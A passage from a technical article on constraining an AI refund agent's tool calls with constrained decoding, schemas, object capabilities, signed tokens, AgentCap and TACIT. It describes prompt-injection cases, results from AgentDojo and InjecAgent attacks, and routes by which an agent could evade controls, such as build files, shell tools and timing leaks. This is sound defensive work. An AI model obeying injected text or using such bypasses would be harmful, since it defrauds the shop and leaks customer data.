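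### Blocking invalid tokens as the model writes

A validator rejects an invalid call after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. Constrained decoding relies on the way a language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, at each step scoring every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure as a loop:

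1. The decoding engine updates its record of what the model has written so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden at this point.
3. The model scores all the tokens.
4. The engine removes the forbidden ones, and the sampler picks from the rest.
5. The new token joins the text, and the loop repeats until the model ends its output.

To compute the mask, the engine first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text piece by piece. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which an object becomes a chain of rules, one per property, and `anyOf` becomes a set of alternatives. A numeric limit can become a rule about digits. For example, a whole number from 1 to 500 is one digit from 1 to 9, two digits not starting with 0, three digits starting with 1 to 4, or 500.

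Suppose a customer's message has persuaded the model to refund $900. If the model writes one digit at a time and the tool accepts only whole dollars, the steps are:

| Text so far | Most likely next token | Mask | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"amount": ` | `9` | Allowed | `9` |
| `"amount": 9` | `0` | Allowed | `0` |
| `"amount": 90` | `0` | Forbidden, since 900 exceeds 500 | `,` |

The mask turned a call that would have broken R1 into a valid call for a $90 refund, which nobody requested. A validator would have rejected the original call and returned an error. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case from arithmetic, in which a model is about to write "89,000", the mask forbids the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead.

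The mask makes the approval code even weaker evidence of approval. If an engine compiled Caldeira's rule into its grammar, then once the model had written an amount above $10,000, the mask would force it to include the code before it could finish the call.

Masks can also enforce rules that are not in a schema. The system Agent-C, for example, uses constrained decoding to enforce rules about the order of calls.

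### What the vendors' strict modes accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer constrained decoding, often as an option called strict mode. In Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for example, the developer adds `strict: true` to a tool's definition. Each vendor supports only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* attributes the gaps to performance and technical reasons. In 2024 an OpenAI engineer, quoted in Willison's *openai structured outputs*, said the company first converts each schema into a context-free grammar and leaves out some complex features to keep this fast.

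The rules in the refund schema fare differently from one vendor to the next. A comparison by dottxt, which sells a competing service, lists these differences:

| Keyword | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `minLength`, `maxLength` | Yes | No | No |
| `pattern` | Yes | Yes | No |

The OpenAI entries are uncertain because RactoGateway, a third-party library, removes all five keywords before sending a schema to OpenAI. A developer who relies on one of these limits should test it with the model in use.

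Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation confirms the entries in its column. A schema that contains `maximum` causes an error. Most of Anthropic's libraries avoid the error by removing the keyword and adding a note such as `{maximum: 500}` to the field's description. Some library helpers then check the finished output against the original schema. R1 is therefore only advice to the model while it writes, and is enforced only if the developer uses one of those helpers or validates the call separately. The shop could instead list all 500 whole-dollar amounts under `enum`, which Anthropic supports, provided the resulting grammar stays within Anthropic's size limits.

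AWS lists the same gap for numeric limits in Bedrock. According to *Structured outputs*, Databricks does not enforce limits on length or size, such as `maxLength`.

R2 needs a different form as well. Anthropic rejects `not` and `oneOf`, and its list of supported keywords does not include `if`, `then` or `else`. RactoGateway treats `not` and all three conditional keywords as unsupported by OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI's strict mode also rejected `oneOf`, as yitopeligo found in *oneOf, allOf Usage has problems with strict mode*, and a reply suggested `anyOf` instead. The shop can write R2 with `anyOf` if it combines the method and the destination in one argument:

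```json
"payout": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "method": { "const": "bank_transfer" },
        "account_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8,12}$" }
      },
      "required": ["method", "account_number"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "method": { "const": "card_refund" } },
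      "required": ["method"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

A card refund now has no field for an account number. This version uses only keywords that Anthropic supports and is arguably clearer than the original, but the tool's code has to change to match.

The same technique does not work for R3. Anthropic allows at most 16 parameters with alternatives across all the strict tools in a request, limits the size of the compiled grammar, and stops compiling after 180 seconds. The list for R3 would be a single parameter with 501 alternatives, so the limit it might exceed is the one on grammar size. A list of 50,001 alternatives would be a poor candidate for any engine.

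### Valid output and correct output

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and used them to test six decoding engines, including OpenAI's and Google's. They measured how many schemas each engine accepted and how often its output then complied. On schemas for function calls, OpenAI accepted 89% and Google 86%, and the output complied every time. On the hardest set, OpenAI accepted only 9%, though its output again complied every time. Guidance, an open-source engine, accepted 60% of that set, but its output complied for only 69% of the schemas it accepted.

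A developer finds out at once when an engine rejects a schema, but if the engine accepts the schema and enforces only part of it, a policy limit can be dropped without anyone noticing. Geng and colleagues tested for such cases with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar, another open-source engine, allowed some invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

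Those results date from January 2025, and the engines have since improved. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that four Llama models produced valid arguments in 22% to 67% of their calls without constraints and in 100% with them. Accuracy on the function-calling benchmark also rose, from 46% to 86% for the largest model, whose remaining errors were not schema violations.

Researchers disagree about whether constraints make a model's answers worse. Geng and colleagues found small gains on three reasoning tasks, with accuracy on school mathematics problems rising from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which required formats weakened reasoning. It scores whether each value is correct as well as whether the output fits the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* did not check whether values were correct when it measured coverage.

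Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, separated the effect of schemas from the effect of better information. They gave a model the same tools in three forms: a prose description, a JSON Schema, and a JSON Schema with detailed error messages. All three came from one specification, so they contained the same rules. The agent had to find software faults from logs, settings and code, with 3 to 12 steps per task.

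| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but unhelpful calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Schemas reduced the number of invalid calls by almost a third, but the number of valid calls that did not help with the task more than tripled. The three rows add up to nearly the same total with prose (6.86) as with a schema (6.75), so much of the change may be bad calls moving from one category to another. The detailed error messages made no difference.

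The study used one very small model, with half a billion parameters, which failed every task in all three conditions. The results therefore can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes of every kind. But the results do show why a drop in invalid calls is weak evidence that an agent has become safer or more useful.

### Who gains the guarantee

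Constrained decoding happens where the model runs. The tool's server receives only the finished JSON, and nothing in a `tools/call` request proves that decoding was constrained. A different client might have strict mode turned off. An attacker who can reach the server can write a request for a $9,000 refund by hand.

Only the party that controls the decoder can therefore enforce the guarantee. An agent's developer gets fewer failed calls. The developer also gets some protection against prompt injection, because hostile text cannot make the model write a token that the mask forbids. The owner of a tool that other people's agents call cannot rely on the guarantee. The refund shop controls its own application but probably rents the model, so it depends on a vendor's decoder.

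Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that, even in strict mode, that decoder's output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that fixed text values may come back with different capitalization and no error.

The shop should therefore validate each call against the full schema on its own server, regardless of what the decoder has already enforced. In Caldeira's demonstration, the tool server validates each call before the transfer code runs, and the ledger that records transfers applies the bank's rules again. Server-side validation also lets the shop use `maximum`, `if` and `not`, since the vendor's subset limits only the copy of the schema sent to the model.

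## Giving the agent capabilities instead of names

A schema constrains the arguments a model writes. A designer can also change the tool itself so that the model cannot express a forbidden call.

### Removing arguments and splitting tools

The simplest change is to remove an argument. The model supplies the `destination` for `issue_refund`, so something has to check where the money is going. The shop could instead drop `method` and `destination` and have its own code read the original payment method from the order record. A customer who sends the agent an account number would gain nothing, because the call has no field for it. This enforces R10 and leaves R2 to the shop's code, but a customer who has closed the original bank account now needs a human clerk.

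The shop can also fill in the principal from the session. If a tool called `list_orders(customer_id)` returns a customer's orders, a message could persuade the model to enter somebody else's number. The application already knows who logged in, so it can offer the model `list_orders()` and add the customer number after the model writes the call. This version doesn't suit a staff agent that handles many customers in one conversation. It also makes the server rely on the application to send the right identity with every request.

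Developers can split a broad tool into several narrow ones. For example, `refund_small` could pay up to $200, while `request_refund` could only submit a larger refund for a supervisor to approve, so the agent would have no tool for paying a large refund by itself. But each extra tool adds a description for the model to read and makes it easier to choose the wrong tool. The split also does not stop an agent from making three refunds of $150 instead of one of $450.

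Hiding a broad tool from the model is not enough if calls to it still work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that can write their own tools. The runtime keeps the list of tools the model can see separate from the permissions for each operation, so a new tool lets the agent ask for more but gives it no new permissions over existing files or services.

None of these changes enforces R5. The refund tool still takes an order number, and that number can name any order in the shop.

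### References instead of names

Anyone can write down an order number, so the shop must check at every use whether the caller may act on that order. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it.

Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about computers that ran programs for several users at once. They also introduced the term, according to the history *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or run it. To read from memory, a program gave a pair [*i*, *a*], where *i* was the segment's position in its C-list and *a* was a location within the segment. A program therefore could not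 refer to a segment that was missing from its list.

Most operating systems instead store a list of permitted users with each file, and programs choose files by name from a shared namespace. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the resulting power ambient authority, because a program uses it without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, it gives a name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program. Hardy's confused compiler had this kind of authority. In a capability system, its user would have had to give it a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not have chosen that file as the output.

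*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) works out the version of the model for programming languages, in which a reference to an object is the capability. A program can hold a reference only if it started with it, created the object, or received the reference from something that already held it. Miller contrasts capabilities with data, which anyone can obtain by working out its value. A private key is data in this sense, because a correct guess works as well as the original.

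This distinction matters for agents because a language model produces only text, which is data, so the model never holds a capability itself. The application holds the references and gives the model a numbered list. The model refers to an item by writing its number, much as a program in Dennis and Van Horn's design gave a position in its C-list.

### The refund agent with order handles

For R5, the application can create one object, or handle, for each of the customer's orders when the session starts. In JavaScript, the code might be:

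```js
function makeOrderHandle(order, payments) {
  return Object.freeze({
    summary: () => ({ item: order.item, paid: order.paid }),
    refund: (amount) => payments.refund(order.id, amount)
  });
}

function openSession(customer, db, payments) {
  const handles = new Map();
  db.ordersOf(customer).forEach((order, i) => {
    handles.set(i + 1, makeOrderHandle(order, payments));
  });
  return handles;
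}

function refundTool(handles, args) {
  const order = handles.get(args.order);
  if (!order) throw new Error("no such order");
  return order.refund(args.amount);
}
```

The `payments` object can refund any order in the shop. `makeOrderHandle` wraps it in a weaker object whose `refund` method always applies to the same order. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. `customer` comes from the login, so the model cannot influence it.

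Suppose the customer has bought a kettle and a lamp, which the model is shown as orders 1 and 2. The customer then writes, "Please also refund B-7731, my sister's order." If the model complies, it might call the tool with `{"order": "B-7731", "amount": 80}`. The table contains only the keys 1 and 2, so the tool returns "no such order". A call with order 3 fails in the same way. Retrying doesn't help, because no value of `order` refers to the sister's purchase.

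An ownership check inside `issue_refund` would also have blocked this call. But the developer would have to repeat that check in every tool that accepts an order number, including those that display an order, cancel it or change its address, and forgetting it in one would leave that tool unprotected. With handles, the shop decides ownership once, in `ordersOf`. R5 still depends on the same information, but the shop uses it at the start of the session instead of at each call. A mistake in `ordersOf` would therefore affect every tool, and a handle would keep working even if the shop later found that the order belonged to somebody else.

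### Passing capabilities on and taking them back

The shop can deal with the outdated handle by putting a forwarding object in front of it:

```js
function makeRevocable(order) {
  let target = order;
  const handle = Object.freeze({
    refund: (amount) => {
      if (!target) throw new Error("access withdrawn");
      return target.refund(amount);
    }
  });
  const revoke = () => { target = null; };
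  return { handle, revoke };
}
```

The agent's session receives `handle`, and the shop keeps `revoke`. After the shop calls `revoke`, the session still has its handle, but the handle no longer gives access to anything, either for the session or for anyone the agent has passed it to. Redell described this method in 1974, yet Miller and colleagues found researchers still claiming decades later that capability systems could not withdraw access. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute such claims to analyses that looked only at the arrangement of access rights. Revocation doesn't change that arrangement, because the agent still has permission to use the forwarder.

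A forwarder is safe only if the object behind it gives out no other references. If `order.customer()` returned the full customer record, the agent could keep that record after the shop revoked the order. Miller describes a stronger pattern, the membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction and can disable all of them at once.

To pass a capability to another agent, an agent must already hold a reference to that agent. For example, the refund agent can have a fraud-checking agent look at an order only if it already holds references to both. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can never become connected, so whoever sets up the session controls where authority can spread. The refund agent can also attenuate a capability before delegating it, for example by passing on a handle that has `summary` but no `refund`.

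The references a party holds don't show everything it can bring about. Miller distinguishes permission, the right to use an object directly, from authority, the ability to cause effects on it by any route. In his example, Bob lacks permission to write to a password file, but Alice has it and writes whatever Bob asks, so Bob has authority over the file. Similarly, the shop's customers hold no handles but can get refunds by asking an agent that does. Capabilities restrict these refunds to the customer's own orders, but they don't stop a customer from talking the agent into an undeserved refund on one of them. The survey *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) reports a proof that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack.

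### Languages that remove the other routes

The model works only if code has no way to affect an object except through a reference. Most programming languages provide other ways. In C++, a program can turn a number into a pointer and so forge a reference. In Java, two objects can communicate through a shared static variable without having been introduced, and some system classes that carry authority are available by name to any code. Object-capability languages close these routes:

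| Language | Based on | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| E | A new design | Changeable global state, and built-in names that carry authority |
| Joe-E | Java | Static variables that can change, and some uses of reflection (the facility by which code inspects and calls other code by name) |
| Hardened JavaScript, earlier Secure EcmaScript | JavaScript | The ability to alter shared built-in objects, and access to the network, files or web page unless the host program passes it in |

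The refund example doesn't strictly need such a language, because only the shop's own code runs there and the model can only send a number. The restrictions become necessary when untrusted code, such as a third-party library or code the agent wrote, runs in the same program. A system called TACIT addresses this case. Koepe found that programmers rarely use the object-capability model, mostly because global and static variables are convenient.

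### Tokens that travel between machines

An object reference exists only inside a running program. MCP treats each request as independent, so if a server issues handles for orders over the network, each request has to include the authority, usually as a signed token.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can weaken without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key *k* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that nobody can calculate without the key or run backwards. Each added restriction, or caveat, uses the previous signature as the key for the next:

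*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon for refunds, and the shop's application adds "order = A-1042" and then "before 14:30". A holder can add "amount ≤ 120", because adding a caveat requires only the latest signature. To remove "before 14:30", the holder would need the signature from before that caveat was added, which is no longer in the token. The payment service knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain of signatures and then test each caveat against the request.

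A macaroon is still a string of characters, and anyone who copies it can use it. In this respect it is more like a door key than an object reference. Miller and colleagues stress that the owner of a key can give copies to anyone, while a program can send an object reference only to objects it can already reach. The shop should therefore keep macaroons out of the text the model reads, or an injected instruction could make the model paste one into an email.

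### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) places an authorization layer between an agent and its MCP tools. For each proposed call, the layer issues a signed token tied to one agent and one session. The token states the action, resource and declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a number of permitted calls. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

The policy engine issues a token only if the request passes seven checks:

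1. The system has not isolated the agent for earlier misbehavior.
2. The requested capability is in the catalog.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, do not come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisite capabilities in this session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel for sending it out.

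Some of these checks are weaker than they sound. The model supplies the purpose, so check 4 shows only that the label is an approved one. Check 6 would not enforce R8, because a token for the identity-check tool shows that the agent was allowed to run the check, not that the customer passed it. Unlike the handles above, an AgentCap token is not automatically bound to one order, because the resource in a policy is a fixed name. In the sample banking policy, a single grant covers all transfers and the recipient remains an ordinary argument, so the system needs check 3.

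An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token has action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

The gateway follows the chain from the last token back to the first and checks the signature, the limits and any revocation at each step. Because *d* falls with each new token, no chain can grow indefinitely.

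The trust score deals with a caller that keeps trying. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, and each denial or other anomaly multiplies its score by 0.7. Three in a row bring it to 0.274, and the system isolates the agent. These settings may be too strict for a shop. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so one denial, which leaves a new agent at 0.56, would suspend its payments. Each normal action closes only 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8.

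Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks, with 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. They ran each model on the same tasks with and without the system:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
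| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some were meant only to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Some used an argument that the policy did not protect, and others used a malicious value from a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. In the last two groups, the software enforced its policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete.

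On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o also completed more tasks with AgentCap (78%) than with Progent (68%), a system in which the model generates a policy for each task. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not predicted.

These are large reductions for a system that adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per check, but the tests favored it because Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, then froze them before the runs. A shop has to write its policy before it knows what customers will ask for, so it should expect more wrongful refusals or more gaps. The benchmark runs also used all seven checks together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the tokens and how much from tracing the source of arguments.

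### Where the policy is written

AgentCap keeps its rules in a separate policy file, but the order handles have no such file. The code above enforces R5, though no line in it contains the rule that an agent may refund only the current customer's orders. The rule follows from what `ordersOf` returns, what each handle leaves out, and the lack of any other way to reach an order.

In *The Need for Capability Policies*, Drossopoulou and Noble (2013) consider the key problem with capability programming to be that the code enforcing a policy is scattered and mixed with code that does other work. Their example is a small electronic money system in which purses hold balances and only the holder of the mint object can create new money. In the Joe-E version, that rule depends on a test in the `deposit` method, on fields marked private and final, and on how two constructors set those fields. The same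 few lines also carry out ordinary transfers. If someone added a harmless-looking method that returned a purse's mint, anyone holding a purse could create money.

The refund code could fail in the same way. A developer who wants to recommend products might add a `related()` method that returns the handles of other orders for the same item. No existing line would change, but the agent could now refund strangers' orders. To check whether the shop still enforced R5, a reviewer would have to read all the code that touches an order.

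Miller had argued some years earlier that access control should not be a separate layer, because good modular design already gives each object only what it needs for its work. That is sound advice for programmers, but it gives an auditor nothing to compare with a written policy.

*Declarative Policies for Capability Control* (Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues, 2014) answers the objection more directly by attaching a readable policy to the capability. One kind of policy lists the components that may use a capability, and checks at run time stop any others. A stricter kind lists the components that may influence its use, even indirectly, and a type system enforces it before the program runs. In the paper's example, an advertisement on a web page must not affect the browser's stored data, although it interacts with a component that can write there. The first kind would suit the shop, since it could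 keep order handles away from a recommendation component. The second would be too strict if it left the customer off the list, because a customer's message influences every refund.

Later work made it possible to state the rule for a whole module and prove that the code satisfies it. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2020), in *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs*, point out a weakness in ordinary specifications, which describe what each method does when called. A bank could meet the specification for every listed method and still contain another, `steal`, that empties all the accounts. Their language, Chainmail, therefore lets programmers state necessary conditions. For example, an account's balance may change only if some object outside the bank's code already has access to that account, and the bank's code must not give outsiders access to further accounts. These conditions rule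 out `steal` but still allow a new method that only counts deposits. A similar condition on orders would rule out `related()`.

Chainmail could express such rules, but a proof also has to cover calls from trusted code to unknown code. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) provides a logic for this. In its example, a shop passes its bank account to an unknown buyer's `pay` method, and the buyer must not be able to empty the account. Withdrawals require a key. The proof shows that if the buyer has no route to the key before the call and the shop's code never reveals it, the balance cannot fall during the call. The logic also exposes a faulty version in which anyone may replace the key. Its withdrawal method is unchanged and looks safe by itself, but a thief can set a new key and use it to withdraw money.

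These specifications give the auditor a short statement to read and a computer-checked proof that the code satisfies it. But the logic covers a small language similar to Joe-E, so a shop that works in JavaScript would first have to model its code in that language. Someone also has to write the conditions and the proof. For a module as small as the order handles, it may be more realistic to state the rule briefly and carefully review every method that returns a reference.

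### Rules that need a calculation or a running total

A reference settles which order the agent can refund, but it places no limit on the amount. To enforce R3, the $500 cap on the refund and store credit together, the handle's `refund` method has to add the two numbers. R7, the limit of $1,000 in any 24 hours, also needs the record of earlier refunds. Both checks can go into the objects behind the references:

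```js
const DAY = 24 * 60 * 60 * 1000;   // in milliseconds

function makeLimit(clock) {
  let paid = [];
  return Object.freeze({
    spend: (sum) => {
      const now = clock();
      paid = paid.filter(p => now - p.time < DAY);
      const total = paid.reduce((t, p) => t + p.sum, 0);
      if (total + sum > 1000) throw new Error("24-hour limit reached");
      paid.push({ time: now, sum });
    }
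  });
}

function makeOrderHandle(order, payments, limit) {
  return Object.freeze({
    refund: (amount, credit) => {
      if (amount + credit > 500) throw new Error("over $500 in total");
      limit.spend(amount + credit);
      return payments.refund(order.id, amount, credit);
    }
  });
}
```

All of a customer's handles must share one `limit` object. Suppose the agent refunds $500 on one order and $400 on another, then tries to refund $200 on a third. The shared total would reach $1,100, so `spend` rejects the third refund. If each handle had its own limit, all three refunds would go through. Miller uses the same structure in a small example, where one object can only raise a counter and another can only lower it. The shop could give the handles `spend` and give a supervisor a separate object that resets the total.

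The handle holds the order record, so it can enforce R4 in the same way, by comparing the refund with the price paid. It can also enforce R6 if it has a clock. These are ordinary checks, but the capability prevents the agent from reaching `payments` without going through them.

R7 also needs a total that outlasts the session. The `limit` object above exists only in memory, so the total would restart at zero if a customer opened a second conversation. The shop has to keep the total in its database and check and update it in a single step, or two agents working at once could both pass the check before either had recorded a refund. A signed token doesn't remove this need, because using it doesn't change its contents. AgentCap's gateway counts the calls made with each token but not the dollars refunded, so a budget of three calls would allow three refunds of $500.

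## Checking agent-written code with capability types

The order handles protect the shop partly because the model can only send a number. Some agents instead write whole programs that use loops and conditions to combine several tools, so untrusted code holds the references itself. But a compiler can examine a whole program before any of it runs, which is impossible with a series of separate tool calls.

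Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a compiler to restrict what an agent can do. Their system, TACIT, is an MCP server. The agent makes a tool call containing a program in Scala, a general-purpose language. The Scala compiler checks the program, and the server runs it only if the check succeeds. Otherwise the agent receives the compiler's error messages and can try again. The program can reach files, networks and other software only through a library that comes with the server. The project's README, copied in Glama's *TACIT*, advises users to switch off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools, because the agent could use them to bypass the compiler.

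### Types that list capabilities

In most typed languages, a function's type gives the types of its input and output. Capture checking, an experimental extension of Scala, adds the capabilities that the function may use. In the notation of Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview*, `A ->{c} B` is the type of a function from `A` to `B` that may use the capability `c`. The names in braces form the capture set. The function can use only these capabilities, but it need not use all of them.

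Suppose the agent's program has two capabilities: `kettle`, which can refund the customer's kettle, and `log`, which can write to the shop's log. The shop wants a function that only writes a log entry:

```scala
// accepted
val note: Int ->{log} Unit =
  amount => log.write(s"Proposed refund: $amount dollars")

// rejected
val note: Int ->{log} Unit =
  amount => kettle.refund(amount)
```

The second function uses `kettle`, so its actual type is `Int ->{kettle} Unit`, which does not fit the declared type.

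A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type is simply `A -> B`. It can calculate a result, but it cannot pay, send, write or print anything. Odersky and colleagues use the term local purity for the ability to require this of one part of a program. The shop could use it to preview refunds. The agent supplies a rule for calculating them, and a clerk sees the amounts before any money moves:

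```scala
def preview(orders: List[Order], rule: Order -> Int): List[Int] =
  orders.map(rule)

// accepted
preview(orders, o => o.paid / 2)

// rejected
preview(orders, o => { kettle.refund(o.paid); o.paid })
```

The compiler rejects any rule that could use the handle, including one that pays out only for certain orders, which a trial run could miss.

### Data that a program can use but not send

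TACIT protects secrets by wrapping them in a type called `Classified`, which the agent has no permission to open. The wrapper's `map` method applies a pure function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The shop could use it for R11, the rule against disclosing customer data:

```scala
val file: Classified[CustomerFile] = readCustomerFile()

// accepted: the result is a Classified[String]
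val city = file.map(f => f.city)

// rejected: the function uses mail
file.map(f => mail.send(f.city))
```

If the program prints a wrapped value, the model reads only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal can show the real text. For tasks that require understanding language, such as summarizing, the program can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose answer comes back wrapped.

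The wrapper also prevents a leak that data labels miss. In the earlier store-credit example, a fraud note in customer B's file changed what the agent offered customer A. If B's file is wrapped, only code inside `map` can test for the fraud note, and that code cannot send a message. The compiler verifies this from the program, without comparing two runs.

However, `Classified` does not distinguish one customer from another. TACIT assumes that the user may see the hidden data, but the shop's user is a customer, who may not see other customers' data. A program that displayed B's wrapped file on A's screen would still compile. The shop would have to keep B's file out of A's session or give each customer's data its own type.

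### Access that ends with its block

The library can also lend a capability for the length of one block of code. Here, `withOrder` lends the handle for one of the customer's orders and returns whatever the block returns:

```scala
def withOrder[T](number: Int)(op: OrderHandle^ => T): T = ...

// accepted
withOrder(1) { order => order.refund(120); "refunded" }

// rejected
val later = withOrder(1) { order => () => order.refund(120) }
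later()
```

The first block uses the handle and returns plain text. The second returns a function that would make the refund later. That function has `order` in its capture set, but `order` does not exist outside the block, so the compiler cannot find a valid type for the result `T`. A program therefore cannot save a handle for a later turn of the conversation. The forwarding object described earlier could also withdraw access, but only if the shop remembered to call `revoke`.

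### What safe mode forbids

Ordinary Scala has several features that let code escape these checks. Safe mode is a restricted version of the language without them. Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

1. No unchecked type casts or pattern matches, because they could give a value a type that omits its capabilities.
2. No features from the `caps.unsafe` module, which can exempt code from tracking.
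3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which suppress compiler checks.
4. No reflection at run time, because the compiler cannot tell which methods the code will call.
5. Capture checking must be on, including for changes to stored data, so that pure functions really hold no capabilities.
6. Programs may use global objects only if those objects are also safe, because a library call could otherwise have an effect that no type shows.

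Library authors can exempt a module by marking it `@assumeSafe`, which makes them responsible for its safety. The page's example is a mailer that asks the user to confirm each email. For R9, the shop could write a module that asks a supervisor before any refund above $200. The compiler would stop the agent's code from bypassing this module, but would not check that the module asks the right person.

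Safe mode still allows exceptions, since errors such as division by zero can happen almost anywhere. An exception could carry secret data out of a pure function, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values.

Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues leave a proof for safe mode to future work. The software is also young. According to its README, lampepfl's *TACIT* enforced these restrictions in March 2026 by searching programs for forbidden patterns, which can miss violations that the patterns don't cover. By October it could also use the compiler's safe mode.

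### What the compiler proves and what the library checks

The compiler can determine which capabilities a program might use. It usually cannot determine which file path or web host the program will choose, because the program may work that out as it runs. TACIT divides the work accordingly:

| Question | Decided by |
|---|---|
| Can this code use the network at all? | Compiler |
| Is this host on the permitted list? | Library, at run time |
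| Can a file handle outlive its block? | Compiler |
| Is this path inside the permitted folder? | Library, at run time |
| Can code inside `map` send anything out? | Compiler |
| Is this command on the permitted list? | Library, at run time |

The same division applies to `withOrder(1)`. The compiler checks that 1 is a whole number, but the shop's own code has to find the customer's first order, and R5 depends on that lookup.

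External commands run outside Scala, so the guarantee for them depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox. But `sbt` is a build tool that runs code from the project's build file, so an agent that can edit that file can make `sbt` run almost anything.

The agent could also leak a secret one bit at a time by making a pure function run longer for some values than for others. The types do not prevent wrong actions that the agent has permission to take. People also have to trust about 1,000 lines of library code. The README says `Classified` protects "confidentiality, not integrity". By default, an agent can overwrite a secret file that it cannot read.

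### Testing for leaks

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injection attacks, which gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with authority, such as a system administrator. Two models went through all 131 trials with the secrets wrapped and again with the secrets as plain text:

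| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, secrets wrapped | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, plain text | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, secrets wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

With plain text, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came from the 11 trials in which the user asked for secrets. The 100% result mainly confirms that the software works as designed, since a wrapped secret has no direct way into the agent's output. Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, possibly because it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

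The trials measured only whether secrets appeared in the agent's output, not other harm such as deleted files or, in the shop's case, an undeserved refund. The attacks came from a fixed set, although some included ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets.

For a broader test, Odersky and colleagues adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, the collection of attacks also used to test AgentCap. No attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 963 succeeded against o4-mini-high. In that attack, the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in one hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker.

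In this version, the functions that read emails, files, bank transactions and reviews return wrapped values, which keeps most injected text away from the model that writes the program. This would not protect a refund agent from its customers' messages, because the agent has to read them.

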